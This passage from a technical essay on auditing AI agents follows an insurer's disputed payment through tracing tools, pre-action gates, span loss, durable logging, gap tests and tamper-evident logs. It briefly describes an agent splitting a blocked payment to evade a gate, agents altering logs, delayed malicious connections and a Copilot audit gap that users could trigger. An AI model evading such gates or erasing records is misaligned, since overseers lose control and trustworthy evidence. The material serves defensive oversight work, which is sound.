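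Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this by attaching labels to the things an agent touches. AgentLoupe also uses eBPF and reads model traffic before encryption. When an agent sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe gives the program a numbered label, which then spreads by fixed rules:

1. A program that the labelled program starts inherits the label.
2. When a labelled program writes a file, the file receives the label.
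3. A program that later opens or runs the file takes the label from it.
4. Network connections carry labels from the sending program to the receiving one in a similar way.

In the insurer's case, the agent would receive a label with the number of the afternoon's model call and pass it to the payment file. The scheduled job would take on the same label when it opened the file at midnight, so the record of the job's connection to the vendor would include that number. An auditor could then trace the connection back to the model call through the records, without guessing from times or matching text.

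If every program that touched a labelled file passed the label on indefinitely, most of the machine might eventually seem connected to one prompt. AgentLoupe limits this spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt. If the agent already has an older label, for instance from reading a file from an earlier session, AgentLoupe records a pointer to the old label instead of merging the two.

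Bao and colleagues tested two cases. In one, a compromised agent set up a scheduled task that made an outside connection an hour later. In the other, an instruction that an agent saved during one session changed what an agent did in a later session. AgentLoupe traced both back to the model interactions that began them. The researchers argue from AgentSight's design that it could not have made either link, but they do not report running it on the two cases.

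They measured the overhead of both tools by running Claude Code on similar tasks and averaging five runs. The table compares their results with AgentSight's original ones. The two papers' figures come from different projects and machines, so small differences between them mean little.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues' test | AgentLoupe with labels off | AgentLoupe in full |
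|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 6.7% |

The two averages for AgentSight match, but the figures for individual tasks differ, which suggests that an average is a poor guide to any particular job. The −0.1% is presumably noise, since an observer should not make a program faster. Labels account for nearly all of the overhead when compiling, which involves many file operations and few model calls. The insurer's agent spends most of its time waiting for models, so it might slow down less. Even an 8% overhead would add only about 1.1 seconds to the 14.2-second claim.

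The reliability of the labels is a bigger uncertainty. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections, and two successful cases are not enough to estimate those rates. A file that holds payment instructions from 300 claims would be particularly hard to handle because AgentLoupe labels the whole file rather than each line, so an auditor might link the scheduled job to the wrong claim. The kernel also keeps the labels in one machine's memory, so they would not follow the payment into the vendor's system and would probably not survive a restart.

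AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 kilobytes of a message at a time, and it marks messages that it cut short or that lost data. Any audit record should include such marks, so that an auditor who finds no mention of approval in a prompt can at least check whether part of the prompt is missing.

### When the recorder can refuse

A gate must approve an action before it runs, so it can delay or stop the action. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gate that members of their group developed. When a model requests a tool call, Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the organisation's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for human review.

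Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the calls and at most 23.1 for 99%. The 640-euro claim involved three tool calls, so a gate this fast would add around 25 milliseconds to the 14.2 seconds it took. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had selected, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

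That 1.2% represents only six calls, so the true rate for similar calls could plausibly range from about 0.4% to 2.6%. The rate could matter a good deal to the insurer, whose 40,000 claims a month produce 120,000 tool calls at three calls a claim. A rate of 1.2% would mean 1,440 false alarms a month. The insurer's calls might be easier or harder to judge than the ones in the test. The researchers note that independent replication would strengthen their results.

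The delay depends mainly on how the gate makes its decisions. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate inside an operating system that combines simple rules with a language model's judgement of each call. The simple checks take about 11 microseconds, but the model's judgement raises the total to about 358 milliseconds. This gate would delay the 640-euro claim, which has three tool calls, by more than a second. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system in which 170 fixed rules handle clear cases within milliseconds and a language model judges only ambiguous ones. With the rules it would use in practice, the system judged 95% of 300 test scenarios correctly. The insurer's approval rule needs no model, because a program can compare an amount with 1,000 and look for a matching approval.

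A gate can create evidence that an observer cannot, because it performs the rule check itself. An observer can record that the agent paid 4,200 euros at 09:58, but it can record a rule check only if another component performs one. A gate can store the rule's version, the amount, the approval it found and its decision before the money leaves. Nian and colleagues point out that Aegis records allowed, blocked, held and approved calls as separate states. The record of a successful payment can therefore include an earlier refusal or a wait for a manager's approval.

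The insurer can make every payment pass through the gate by giving the vendor's password to the gate and not to the agent. Otherwise the agent might reach the vendor by another route, and the gate's log could be accurate but omit the disputed payment. If every payment has to pass through the gate, a payment on the vendor's list with no matching gate record is also a strong sign that something has gone wrong.

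A gate's record shows that the gate allowed a payment, but not that the payment reached the customer's account. Aegis can identify which component made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call. A gate can also accurately record a wrong decision, such as accepting an approval for a different claim.

Unlike an observer, a gate changes what the system does, and its decisions can also affect later actions. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), a gate blocks unwanted requests that a coding agent's tools make to the operating system or the network. The agent then receives an explanation with the tool's output, meant to help it avoid similar actions later in the run. At the insurer, however, if a gate refused a payment of 4,200 euros and explained that payments above 1,000 need approval, the agent might try five payments of 840 euros instead. The rule should therefore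 apply to the total paid on each claim, and the log should keep the refusal alongside the later attempts.

The bigger problem comes when the gate breaks. The insurer can make it fail closed, so that no payment goes through until the gate recovers, or fail open, so that payments continue without a check. Suppose claims arrive evenly throughout a 30-day month and the gate is down for about 4 hours and 20 minutes, as OpenAI's services were in December 2024. Failing closed would make about 240 customers wait, while failing open would let about 12 payments above 1,000 euros go out unchecked and probably without a gate record. AgentTrust's developers wrote automated tests to confirm that it fails safely when individual components break, and an auditor should ask for similar tests of the insurer's gate. The auditor also needs a record of every period in which someone switched the gate off or let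 payments bypass it.

The insurer could largely avoid this drawback by using the gate only for large payments. If the vendor could enforce a limit by claim number, the agent would have its own vendor account with a limit of 1,000 euros per claim. Only the gate could use the account for larger sums. During a failure, small claims would continue and the dozen large ones would wait. The vendor would enforce the limit, so it would hold even if the agent ignored its instructions.

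### A choice for the insurer

For the approval rule, the insurer should put a gate in front of large payments and compare the gate's log with the vendor's list. Code inside the application should supply the details that explain each payment, such as the claim number, the documents and the second agent's estimate. A gateway would help if several teams ran agents in different frameworks, or if the auditor needed every prompt and answer in one place. Probes in the operating system would add less because this agent uses a few fixed tools. They would be far more useful for an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

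The insurer's own recorders cannot trace the payment through the vendor's system unless the vendor shares its spans. The insurer would have to learn from the vendor whether it retried a transfer, sent it through another company or used its own agent to check it for fraud. The contract should therefore state which records the vendor must keep, for how long, and whether an auditor can obtain them directly. These records should include at least the insurer's claim number, the time the request arrived, every transfer attempt and the final result.

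The table applies each choice to the 4,200-euro payment.

| Position | What it could record | Main gap | Whom the auditor must trust | Effect on the agent | Inside the vendor's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code inside the application | Claim number, amount, documents and any approval the application receives | Actions outside the code it covers | The application's developers | Usually small, but can alter timing | Nothing, unless the vendor shares its spans |
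| Gateway to the model | Prompts, answers and the model's request to pay | Whether the payment happened | Whoever runs the gateway and controls other routes to the model | Extra network trip; model calls stop if it fails | Nothing |
| Probes in the operating system | Programs, files and connections, plus model traffic with a tool such as AgentSight | Business meaning and work on other machines | The machine's administrators | About 0.4% to 8% in tests on coding agents | Nothing beyond the connection to it |
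| Vendor's records | Amount, payee, time received and result | Approvals, and attempts that never reached the vendor | The vendor | None | Whatever the vendor keeps and agrees to disclose |
| Gate before payment | Rule, amount, approval found and decision, including refusals | Payments by another route, and the final transfer | Whoever writes the gate's rules and can switch it off | Milliseconds for simple rules; payments wait or go unchecked if it fails | Only the vendor's reply, if the gate records it |

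## Checking that no records are missing

A gate or a tracing library can record the right facts and still lose them on the way to storage. Until the auditor of the 4,200-euro payment knows how complete the insurer's records are, the missing approval record is only weak evidence that nobody approved the payment. Any conclusion about the month's other payments is also uncertain, because the auditor can sample only payments that appear on a list.

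### How records disappear

Trace sampling is usually a deliberate choice. According to OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification*, the software keeps every trace by default, but a service that receives a request from another service follows the caller's decision. If the insurer's website starts each trace and keeps only 10% of them, the claims agent will also drop the other 90%, even if nobody has changed the agent's settings.

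Suppose the agent makes 20 wrongful payments in a month and the insurer keeps 10% of traces at random. On average, 20 × 0.1 = 2 of the traces will survive. The probability that none survives is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12%. There is a 39% chance that at most one survives, and a single trace could easily pass for an isolated mistake. At a sampling rate of 1%, which OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes as quite common for busy systems, the chance that none survives rises to 82%.

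These figures assume head sampling, in which the software decides near the start of a trace whether to keep it. Tail sampling waits until most of the spans are available, so the insurer could keep every trace with a payment above 1,000 euros. That rule would work only if the traces recorded the amount, which many omit. A more typical rule keeps traces with errors or long delays, and would probably discard the disputed payment because it finished quickly and without an error. A tail sampler that cannot keep up with the volume of traces may fall back to a simpler method, so an auditor should ask whether this happened.

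The insurer has little reason to sample its traces, because its 40,000 claims a month average only one every 65 seconds. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second. It advises against sampling for systems that produce only tens of small traces a second, or where regulation forbids discarding data and there is no cheap storage for the unsampled traces.

Spans can be lost unintentionally when a queue fills up. A tracing library usually holds finished spans in memory and sends them in batches to a collector, a program that passes them on to storage. OpenTelemetry's current defaults are a queue of 2,048 spans, batches of up to 512, a send every five seconds and a 30-second limit on each attempt. When the queue is full, OpenTelemetry's Go library drops further spans unless a developer has set it to make the application wait.

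Suppose the insurer is working through a backlog after a storm. The agent produces 100 spans a second, and the collector is unreachable for 60 seconds. The number of spans lost is

100 × 60 − 2,048 = 3,952

or about 3,950. The library may also be holding a batch of 512 that it is trying to send, which would cut the loss to 3,440 if the batch eventually arrived. If the library instead abandons each batch that fails and takes another from the queue, the loss could be much larger.

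In this example the queue fills after about 20 seconds. A claim that arrived 10 seconds into the outage, with the same timings as the 640-euro claim, would keep its damage assessment but lose the payment decision, the payment and the root span. An auditor can find such traces by looking for spans whose parent is missing. This doesn't work if only the payment span is lost, because that span has no children.

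Engineers may not notice these losses for some time. In the forum thread *Grafana UI truncates trace rendering at 2560 spans*, a user's large traces stopped at about 2,560 spans because the tracing library, under its default limits, had silently dropped the rest. That number matches a full queue of 2,048 spans plus one batch of 512. The user had spent days suspecting the display software.

A crash destroys whatever is still in memory. If spans are sent every five seconds, those most at risk are from the last few seconds before the crash, which would show what the agent was doing when it failed. Size limits also remove parts of a span. By default, a span holds at most 128 attributes (named fields) and 128 events, so if a developer recorded 150 rule checks as events on one span, 22 would be missing.

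Storage can also reject spans. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0* requires a server that accepts only part of a batch to report how many spans it rejected. The older *OTLP Specification 1.4.0* directed clients to drop data after a permanent error and recommended counting what they dropped. An auditor should ask for these counts, because a rise during the disputed hour would be direct evidence of loss.

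Other records are missing because the insurer deleted them when their retention period ended, or because a payment took a route that had no recorder. An unrecorded route produces no spans that could be counted as dropped, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the recording system to find the route.

All of these causes except random sampling make the surviving records unrepresentative. This is because queues overflow and programs crash during busy periods and faults, when the agent may also be more likely to skip a step.

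### Storing the record before acting

The insurer could protect a record from crashes by writing it to disk before the agent acts, but the agent would have to wait. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) argues that every design must either make the agent wait or risk losing the record. If a gate lets the agent proceed before the record is safe from a crash, the machine can fail in the interval, after the agent has sent the payment, and lose the record. Neither a background process nor a cryptographic proof removes that interval.

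The argument also applies if the gate sends a copy of the record to a second machine. The copy would protect the record if either machine failed, but the gate would still have to wait for confirmation.

Beshane built a prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, around this constraint. An earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI proposed background logging and reported performance that the released software did not reproduce. The new version checks each request against a rule, writes a numbered record and returns a signed receipt, which it marks as durable if the record should survive a crash. In buffered mode, the prototype passes the record to the operating system, which may still be holding it in memory, and marks the receipt as not durable. In the two durable modes, it waits until the operating system reports that the record has reached storage.

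If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests, because continuing could leave a gap in the record numbers. When it restarts, it removes an incomplete final record but will not open a log that has a missing number or a record that is complete but corrupted.

Beshane measured each mode on one Apple M4 Pro computer, with four workers sending requests at the same time, each with a 2,048-byte prompt. The figures are medians over 20 repetitions of 1,000 requests.

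| Mode | Median delay | 99% of requests finished within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check with no record | 0.0009 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered signed record | 0.142 ms | 0.238 ms | 27,193 |
| Durable record, data synchronised | 16.02 ms | 33.96 ms | 240 |
| Durable record, full synchronisation | 16.01 ms | 29.70 ms | 244 |

Durable records raised the median delay from 142 microseconds to 16 milliseconds, about 113 times as long. Most of that delay is spent waiting for other requests, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order, and each write takes about 4 milliseconds. The median delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to about 32 with eight, while the rate stayed near 243 requests a second. The tests used a single machine, a simple text-matching rule and no network. The guarantee also depends on the storage device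 correctly reporting that it has saved the data.

The delay hardly matters for the insurer. Sixteen milliseconds is about 0.1% of the 14.2 seconds the 640-euro claim took. At 240 records a second, the prototype could write durable records for a month's 40,000 payments in under three minutes.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether saving each decision before answering keeps the log complete when other parts of the system fail. Shaw's gate saves the decision to a database, and if it cannot, it reports that it is unavailable. The records form a hash chain, so each one includes a fingerprint that depends on the record before it. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, frozen programs, broken network connections and full storage. A separate program recorded the requests it sent and the answers it received, and compared them with the log.

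There were 70 runs, five for each fault and five with no fault. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and each decision was in the log exactly once. Shaw then crashed the database five more times with a faster setting that confirms a write before it reaches the disk. Seven decisions that clients had already received were lost from the log, at least one in each run. The hash chain still passed every check, because the missing records were the newest ones and the remaining links were intact.

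The documentation for PostgreSQL, the database Shaw used, warns against the faster setting when a client will take an action outside the database that relies on the transaction being kept. A payment is such an action. The absence of losses in Shaw's tests is encouraging but far from conclusive, because Shaw built both the gate and the checking program, ran everything on one laptop and did not test a power failure.

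### Sharing the wait, or limiting it

Busy systems can save several records in one write to storage, a technique called group commit. If ten records shared a 4-millisecond write, the limit might rise from about 240 records a second to about 2,400. Each caller would still wait for the write to finish, so the guarantee would hold. Tracing libraries also send records in batches, but the application continues without waiting. If the insurer says it "batches" its audit records, an auditor should ask whether the payment waits for the batch to be written.

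Sharing a disk write among several records helps less if most of the delay comes from elsewhere. In Shaw's system, one customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. Each record blocked the next for about 13 milliseconds, and the disk write took only about 2.5 of those. Much of the rest went to exchanges with the database and preparing the record. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange, the gate delivered about one decision a second, although clients were sending 30 requests a second. Moving the database closer to the gate could therefore help more than buying a faster disk.

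Another option is to make only high-stakes actions wait until a durable record is written. If a company's agents make 5,000 tool calls a second and 1% of them move money or delete data, only 50 calls a second would have to wait, well below the 240 a second that Beshane's prototype handled. The other calls could rely on ordinary traces.

The durable record would need to contain every field the relevant rule requires, because the trace holding the other details might be lost. The company should also classify a tool by the most serious thing it can do. A tool that runs scripts belongs in the high-stakes group even if most of the scripts only read files, because a script could also delete them.

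### When logging fails

An organisation must first decide what to do when it cannot store records. Control AU-5 covers this in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CSF Tools' *AU-5* states that the organisation must alert named people or roles within a set time when audit logging fails, and must define any further action itself. The guidance lists overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system and no longer generating records as possible actions. It also allows the organisation to only send the alert.

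For high-impact systems, NIST's standard set of controls adds enhancements to this control, including a warning when storage is nearly full and real-time alerts for failures that the organisation specifies. Another enhancement requires a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced service, when logging fails and no alternative way of logging exists. None of NIST's standard sets includes this enhancement, so an organisation can follow the set for high-impact systems and still let its agents continue unrecorded.

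Tarleton State University's *AU-5* requires systems to either overwrite the oldest audit records or shut down automatically, to prevent incidents that leave no audit record. Shutting down achieves this, but overwriting keeps new events on record while destroying the evidence of earlier incidents, which could include the payment in dispute.

A company can also let its agents continue and record that it did so. In Shaw's system, the client library can let a call run without a decision, but it first saves a gap marker to a file on the machine where it runs. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) defines an "evidence gap" as a call with no decision record, and describes a system that by default lets such calls proceed with an alert. Shaw's system has the same default, so a company that wants its agents to stop must change the setting. An auditor should check which setting was in force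 on the day of the payment.

Shaw tested this part of the system with 17,810 calls while crashing the database, the gate or a store of temporary data. If a call was supposed to stop, it never ran without a recorded approval from the gate. Every call that the settings allowed to continue left a decision record or a gap marker. Sixty-five calls left both because the client timed out while the gate was still processing the request, so adding up checked and unchecked calls would count them twice.

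As with a broken gate, the insurer could hold back only large payments and let smaller ones continue with gap markers. It should keep the markers on a different machine or disk from the main log. Otherwise a full disk could stop it from recording either the payment or the gap.

### Testing for gaps

The simplest test is to look for gaps in the records' sequence numbers. If the gate numbers its decisions from 1 to 2,000 and number 1,417 is absent, the auditor knows that a record is missing, though not what it contained. The test works only if the software assigns each number before the record can be lost. If it assigns numbers as records reach storage, a record lost in the queue never gets one, and the sequence has no gap.

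A sequence with no gaps can also be missing records at the end. If records 1,995 to 2,000 disappear, the numbers from 1 to 1,994 still look complete, as the shortened hash chain did in Shaw's test, so the auditor needs to get the latest number from another source. The insurer could send the gate's latest number to the vendor with each payment, which would leave a copy outside the insurer's control.

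Start and end markers help identify work that stops halfway. The insurer's software could write one record before it asks the vendor to pay and another when the vendor replies. An end record without a start record means that a record is missing. If there is only a start record, the outcome is unknown, so that record alone doesn't prove a payment. In Shaw's 70 runs, the log contained 287 decisions for which the client never received an answer. Another 4,548 arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time Shaw's client library would have stopped waiting.

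Developers will probably have to add such markers themselves. Nian and colleagues observe that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs as identifiable phases. The end marker for a whole claim could also include the number of steps. If the count is eight and the trace has seven, the auditor knows that a step is missing, even if that step is the payment span, which has no children. For quiet periods, the software could write a short record every minute, so that an hour with no entries would suggest that logging had failed.

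A third approach is to perform a known action and check that the expected record appears. Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, found a gap this way in July 2025 in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that he was testing a product that used the log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving the expected entry. He found that a user could also cause this deliberately.

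Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which classified it as important. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft fixed it on 17 August 2025 but reportedly chose not to notify customers. Korman later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the test with a known request and found the file's details in the audit record.

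Office 365 for IT Pros describes the original fault as an audit event that lacked the name of the file. A test that only counted events could have missed it, so the auditor should compare each field with the known action. The fix could not restore earlier entries, so a company investigating a leak from June 2025 cannot treat the lack of a Copilot entry as proof that nobody used Copilot to read the file.

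The insurer's auditor could submit test claims of 640 and 4,200 euros, one that the agent should refuse, and one whose payment request times out and has to be retried. The tests should use the live route to the vendor, since a test system may have different settings. They should also include a period when the collector is unavailable, because a log that is complete under normal conditions may lose records during an outage.

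Known transactions reveal gaps only on the routes they take. To find payments that bypassed the logging, the auditor has to match the insurer's records against an independent ledger, such as the vendor's list. The auditor should match individual payments by reference number, because the totals can agree even when records are missing. If the vendor lists 2,150 large payments and the insurer's log also has 2,150 entries, the log could still be missing 150 payments and contain 150 duplicates from retries. The auditor should also allow for payments made around midnight at the end of the month, which the two records may place in different months.

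A payment that is on the vendor's list but not in the log suggests that the record was lost or that the payment took a route that isn't logged. A log entry with no matching payment on the list may mean that the gate allowed a payment that the agent never sent. If a payment appears in neither, the vendor probably didn't make it, but the insurer might have paid through its bank instead.

Matching is still possible when the insurer samples traces. If it keeps 10% at random, 2,000 large payments should leave about 200 traces, and the count would fall below 170 by chance only about 1% of the time. A count of 150 would suggest that traces were lost for some other reason. OpenTelemetry's most common form of head sampling selects traces by their identifiers, so an auditor with a complete list of identifiers could work out exactly which traces should exist.

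The auditor should also check that the comparison works, for instance by deleting a few entries from a copy of the log and seeing if the matching program reports them missing. Shaw's faster database setting served this purpose by exposing seven losses. Without those losses, a result of zero missing records might have meant only that the program could not detect missing records.

### "Did not happen" or "was not recorded"

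*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu et al., 2026) points out that an auditor can verify every available record and still have no grounds for calling the account complete. The auditor first needs a list of the records that were due, which depends on what happened. If the agent refused a claim, there should be a record of the refusal but none of a payment. For a payment of 4,200 euros, there should be an approval, a payment record and a confirmation from the vendor. The list also needs a cutoff date, so that a confirmation due on Friday is not counted as missing on Thursday.

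The auditor cannot choose between these lists from the gaps alone. If a claim has no payment record, the agent may have refused it, or the insurer may have paid it and lost the record. Only separate evidence that the agent refused the claim, such as a refusal record, can justify leaving the payment record off the list.

Wu and colleagues distinguish three claims about an absent record, which the table applies to the approval.

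| Claim | Evidence needed | What it means for the disputed payment |
|---|---|---|
| The search found no approval | The results of the search | Very little, because the approval may be somewhere the auditor did not look |
| The insurer's records contain no approval now | A complete search of every place that could hold one | The record is missing, but it may have existed earlier |
| No approval record arrived by the deadline | A reliable history of when records arrived and whether any were removed | The insurer recorded the approval late or never recorded it |

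Even the third claim does not prove that nobody approved the payment, since a manager may have approved it in a way that leaves no record. If managers can approve payments only through the approval screen, the auditor still needs evidence that the screen was recording around 09:58, when the money left. It would then be very likely that nobody approved the payment if the sequence numbers were unbroken before and after 09:58, other managers' approvals from 09:50 and 10:05 were present, and test approvals were recorded as expected.

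Wu and colleagues classify an account as complete, incomplete or unknown. An account is incomplete if the auditor can show that at least one required record is missing. It is unknown if the auditor can show neither that a record is missing nor that all of them are present. The insurer's file on the disputed payment would be unknown if the auditor had searched only the claims system, and incomplete if a full search of the approval system, email and backups found no approval.

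"Complete" means only that every record on the list is present. If the insurer left approvals off the list, the account of a payment with no approval could still be complete. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with constructed cases and have not tried it on a working system. In practice, the hardest part would probably be showing that neither the list of due records nor the search for them left anything out.

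A record can also be added late. If an approval dated 09:50 first appears in the file two days after the payment, it may complete the account from then on, but the insurer still missed the deadline for recording it. The auditor should note both the time on the approval and the time it appeared in the file, because the date on the approval does not show when somebody wrote it.

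## Checking that records have not been altered

To find out when a late approval, such as the one dated 09:50, was actually added to the insurer's file, the auditor needs evidence of what the log contained on the day of the payment. That evidence must be something nobody at the insurer could have changed since. Cryptography can provide it, but most methods protect against only some of the people who might alter a log.

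### Who might alter the log

| Who | What they can usually reach | What can expose a change |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who breaks in | Everything on the machine from that moment, including keys in memory | Copies sent elsewhere earlier, or tags made with keys the machine has since erased |
| An administrator | Log files, backups and perhaps the signing key | A key or a copy under someone else's control |
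| The insurer itself | Every file, key and program it runs | A fingerprint that an outside party already holds |
| The agent | Whatever its account can write to, which may include log files if it can run commands | Logging under a separate account or on a separate machine |

The company is the hardest to guard against, because it can order its administrators to hand over keys and can replace the logging software.

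The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new records but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. This stops the agent and most staff from altering records, but if the protection is only a software setting, an administrator may be able to turn it off. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that the auditor must still trust the operator when an append-only log is kept in the operator's own domain. Physical write-once media are stronger. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Prevention requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout.

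### A chain of three records

A hash chain makes each record's fingerprint depend on all the records before it. If mᵢ is the content of record i and H is a hash function, the fingerprint is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

For example, a toy function simple enough to check by hand multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the amount and the approver's number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0, and approver 0 means nobody approved the payment. Somebody later changes the approver in the second record from 0 to 17.

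| Record | Amount | Approver | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 0 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 4,200 | 0, changed to 17 | 112 | 129 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 12 | 799 | 329 |

If the culprit changes only the approver in the second record, the auditor recalculates that record's fingerprint as 129, finds 112 in the file and knows that something is wrong. If the culprit also replaces 112 with 129, the third record fails the check, because its fingerprint should now be 329 and the file has 799. But the culprit can also replace 799 with 329, and then the whole chain passes.

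Real logs use much stronger functions, such as SHA-256. The toy function has only 997 possible results, so it is easy to find a different record with the same fingerprint. There is no practical way to do this with SHA-256. But a stronger function still doesn't prevent someone from altering a record and recalculating the fingerprints, because anyone can run the function.

### Signatures and disposable keys

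A digital signature stops people who lack the private key from rebuilding the chain undetected. The insurer's software signs the latest fingerprint with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An administrator without the private key could calculate the fingerprint 329 but could not sign it. The auditor should obtain the public key separately from the log, because a forger could replace both the signature and a key stored beside it.

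The insurer has the private key, so it can change the approver, recalculate the chain and sign it again. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes the same weakness in an open-source logger for agents, whose owner can delete a day's records, reseal the chain and still have a consistent file. Nian and colleagues propose an integrity scale whose top grade is "signed", so a log rewritten this way would still get that grade.

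An intruder who steals the key could also rewrite earlier records, unless the machine has already destroyed the keys it used for them. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this protection forward integrity. Schneier and Kelsey built a logging scheme that provides it and published a journal version as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

In their scheme, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere both start with a secret key, A₀. For each record, the logging machine calculates a tag from the chain's fingerprint and the current key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

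tagᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ)

Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint of a record, also called a tag, that only someone with the key can calculate. An intruder who breaks in at 10:30 finds the current key but cannot run H backwards to recover the key for a record written at 09:58. The trusted machine can recalculate every key from A₀ and check every tag. The logging machine also writes a special final record when it closes the log, so an intruder cannot cut off the end and present the rest as a complete log.

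The intruder can still write false records after 10:30, and Schneier and Kelsey say no security measure can protect entries made after a takeover. Their scheme also depends on the machine erasing its old keys. An insurer that planned ahead could secretly keep A₀ and forge any record later, so the scheme protects much better against intruders than against the log's owner.

Schneier and Kelsey designed their logging scheme for machines that are often offline. If a reliable connection is always available, they recommend encrypting each record and sending it to the trusted machine immediately. The insurer handles few enough claims to do this, but it would need to find an outside party willing to store the records.

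### Protecting records on a busy machine

Operating-system logs need faster methods, because a busy machine can produce thousands of events a second. Many loggers queue events before protecting them, so an attacker who gains full control quickly enough can edit events still in the queue. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logger designed to prevent this. Nitro uses eBPF to calculate a tag inside the kernel as soon as an event occurs, then immediately changes the key. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores don't have to wait for one another.

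Nitro combines the tags from each core into a running tag and occasionally saves an encrypted copy. Encryption prevents an attack possible on an earlier system that stored its tags unencrypted, in which an attacker could delete the newest records, restore an older tag and pass the check. The saved tags also help an auditor find how far into a damaged log the records are still intact, whereas a single tag for the whole log would show only that something had changed.

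The researchers compared Nitro with other loggers on virtual machines with 36 logical cores, repeating each test 30 times. They report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with everyday programs. In the stress tests, Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2% of its log data, while QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger, lost between 31% and 98%. The researchers also altered logs from two real attack scenarios, 20 times each. Nitro detected the alteration every time and correctly identified the untouched records.

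Even a 2% loss could matter to an auditor looking for a single payment. Like other probes in the operating system, Nitro would not record the manager's approval. An attacker with full control can still wipe the disk, so the machine has to send its logs elsewhere regularly.

### Checking one record among 100,000

Chains are slow to check because the auditor has to recalculate every fingerprint between the record in question and one the auditor trusts. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one event belonged to a chain of 80 million might require 800 megabytes of data, whereas their tree-based log needed 3 kilobytes.

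It uses a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, the root. With four records, the tree looks like this:

```
               root
             /      \
          h12        h34
         /   \      /   \
       h1     h2  h3     h4
       |      |   |      |
     rec 1  rec 2 rec 3  rec 4
```

To check record 2, the auditor needs the record, two fingerprints from the insurer (h1 and h34) and a root the auditor already trusts. The auditor calculates h2 from the record, combines it with h1 to get h12, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this root matches the trusted one, record 2 is unchanged.

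Doubling the number of records adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A tree of 100,000 records needs about 17, since 100,000 is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072). At 32 bytes each, 17 fingerprints take up 544 bytes. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. With such a proof, the insurer could show the auditor that the disputed payment's record is unchanged without revealing any other customer's claim.

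Such a proof can show that the log contains an approval, but not that it lacks one. Crosby and Wallach partly address this by adding searchable labels to the tree. For example, each fingerprint could also cover the largest payment beneath it. If the auditor asked for every payment above 1,000 euros, the server could leave out a branch only by showing a label of 1,000 or less. They use similar labels to let a server delete old records under an agreed policy and prove that it removed nothing else, which would help an insurer that must delete personal data.

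The auditor also has to know that the insurer has only added to the log since the last visit. Crosby and Wallach's server can prove this with a small part of the tree, enough to recalculate both Monday's root and Friday's. If both match the roots the auditor holds, Friday's log still contains all of Monday's records, unchanged and in the same order. But someone has to ask for these proofs, because the server's owner can alter a record without being caught if they know that nobody will ever check it.

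### Keeping a fingerprint outside the company

A witness is an outside party that regularly receives and keeps a fingerprint of the log. In the three-record example, the witness would store the number of records, 3, and the last fingerprint, 799. If the insurer later added manager 17 and signed everything again, its chain would end in 329, and the auditor would see that this doesn't match 799. The witness doesn't need to see the records, but the auditor must get the fingerprint directly from the witness.

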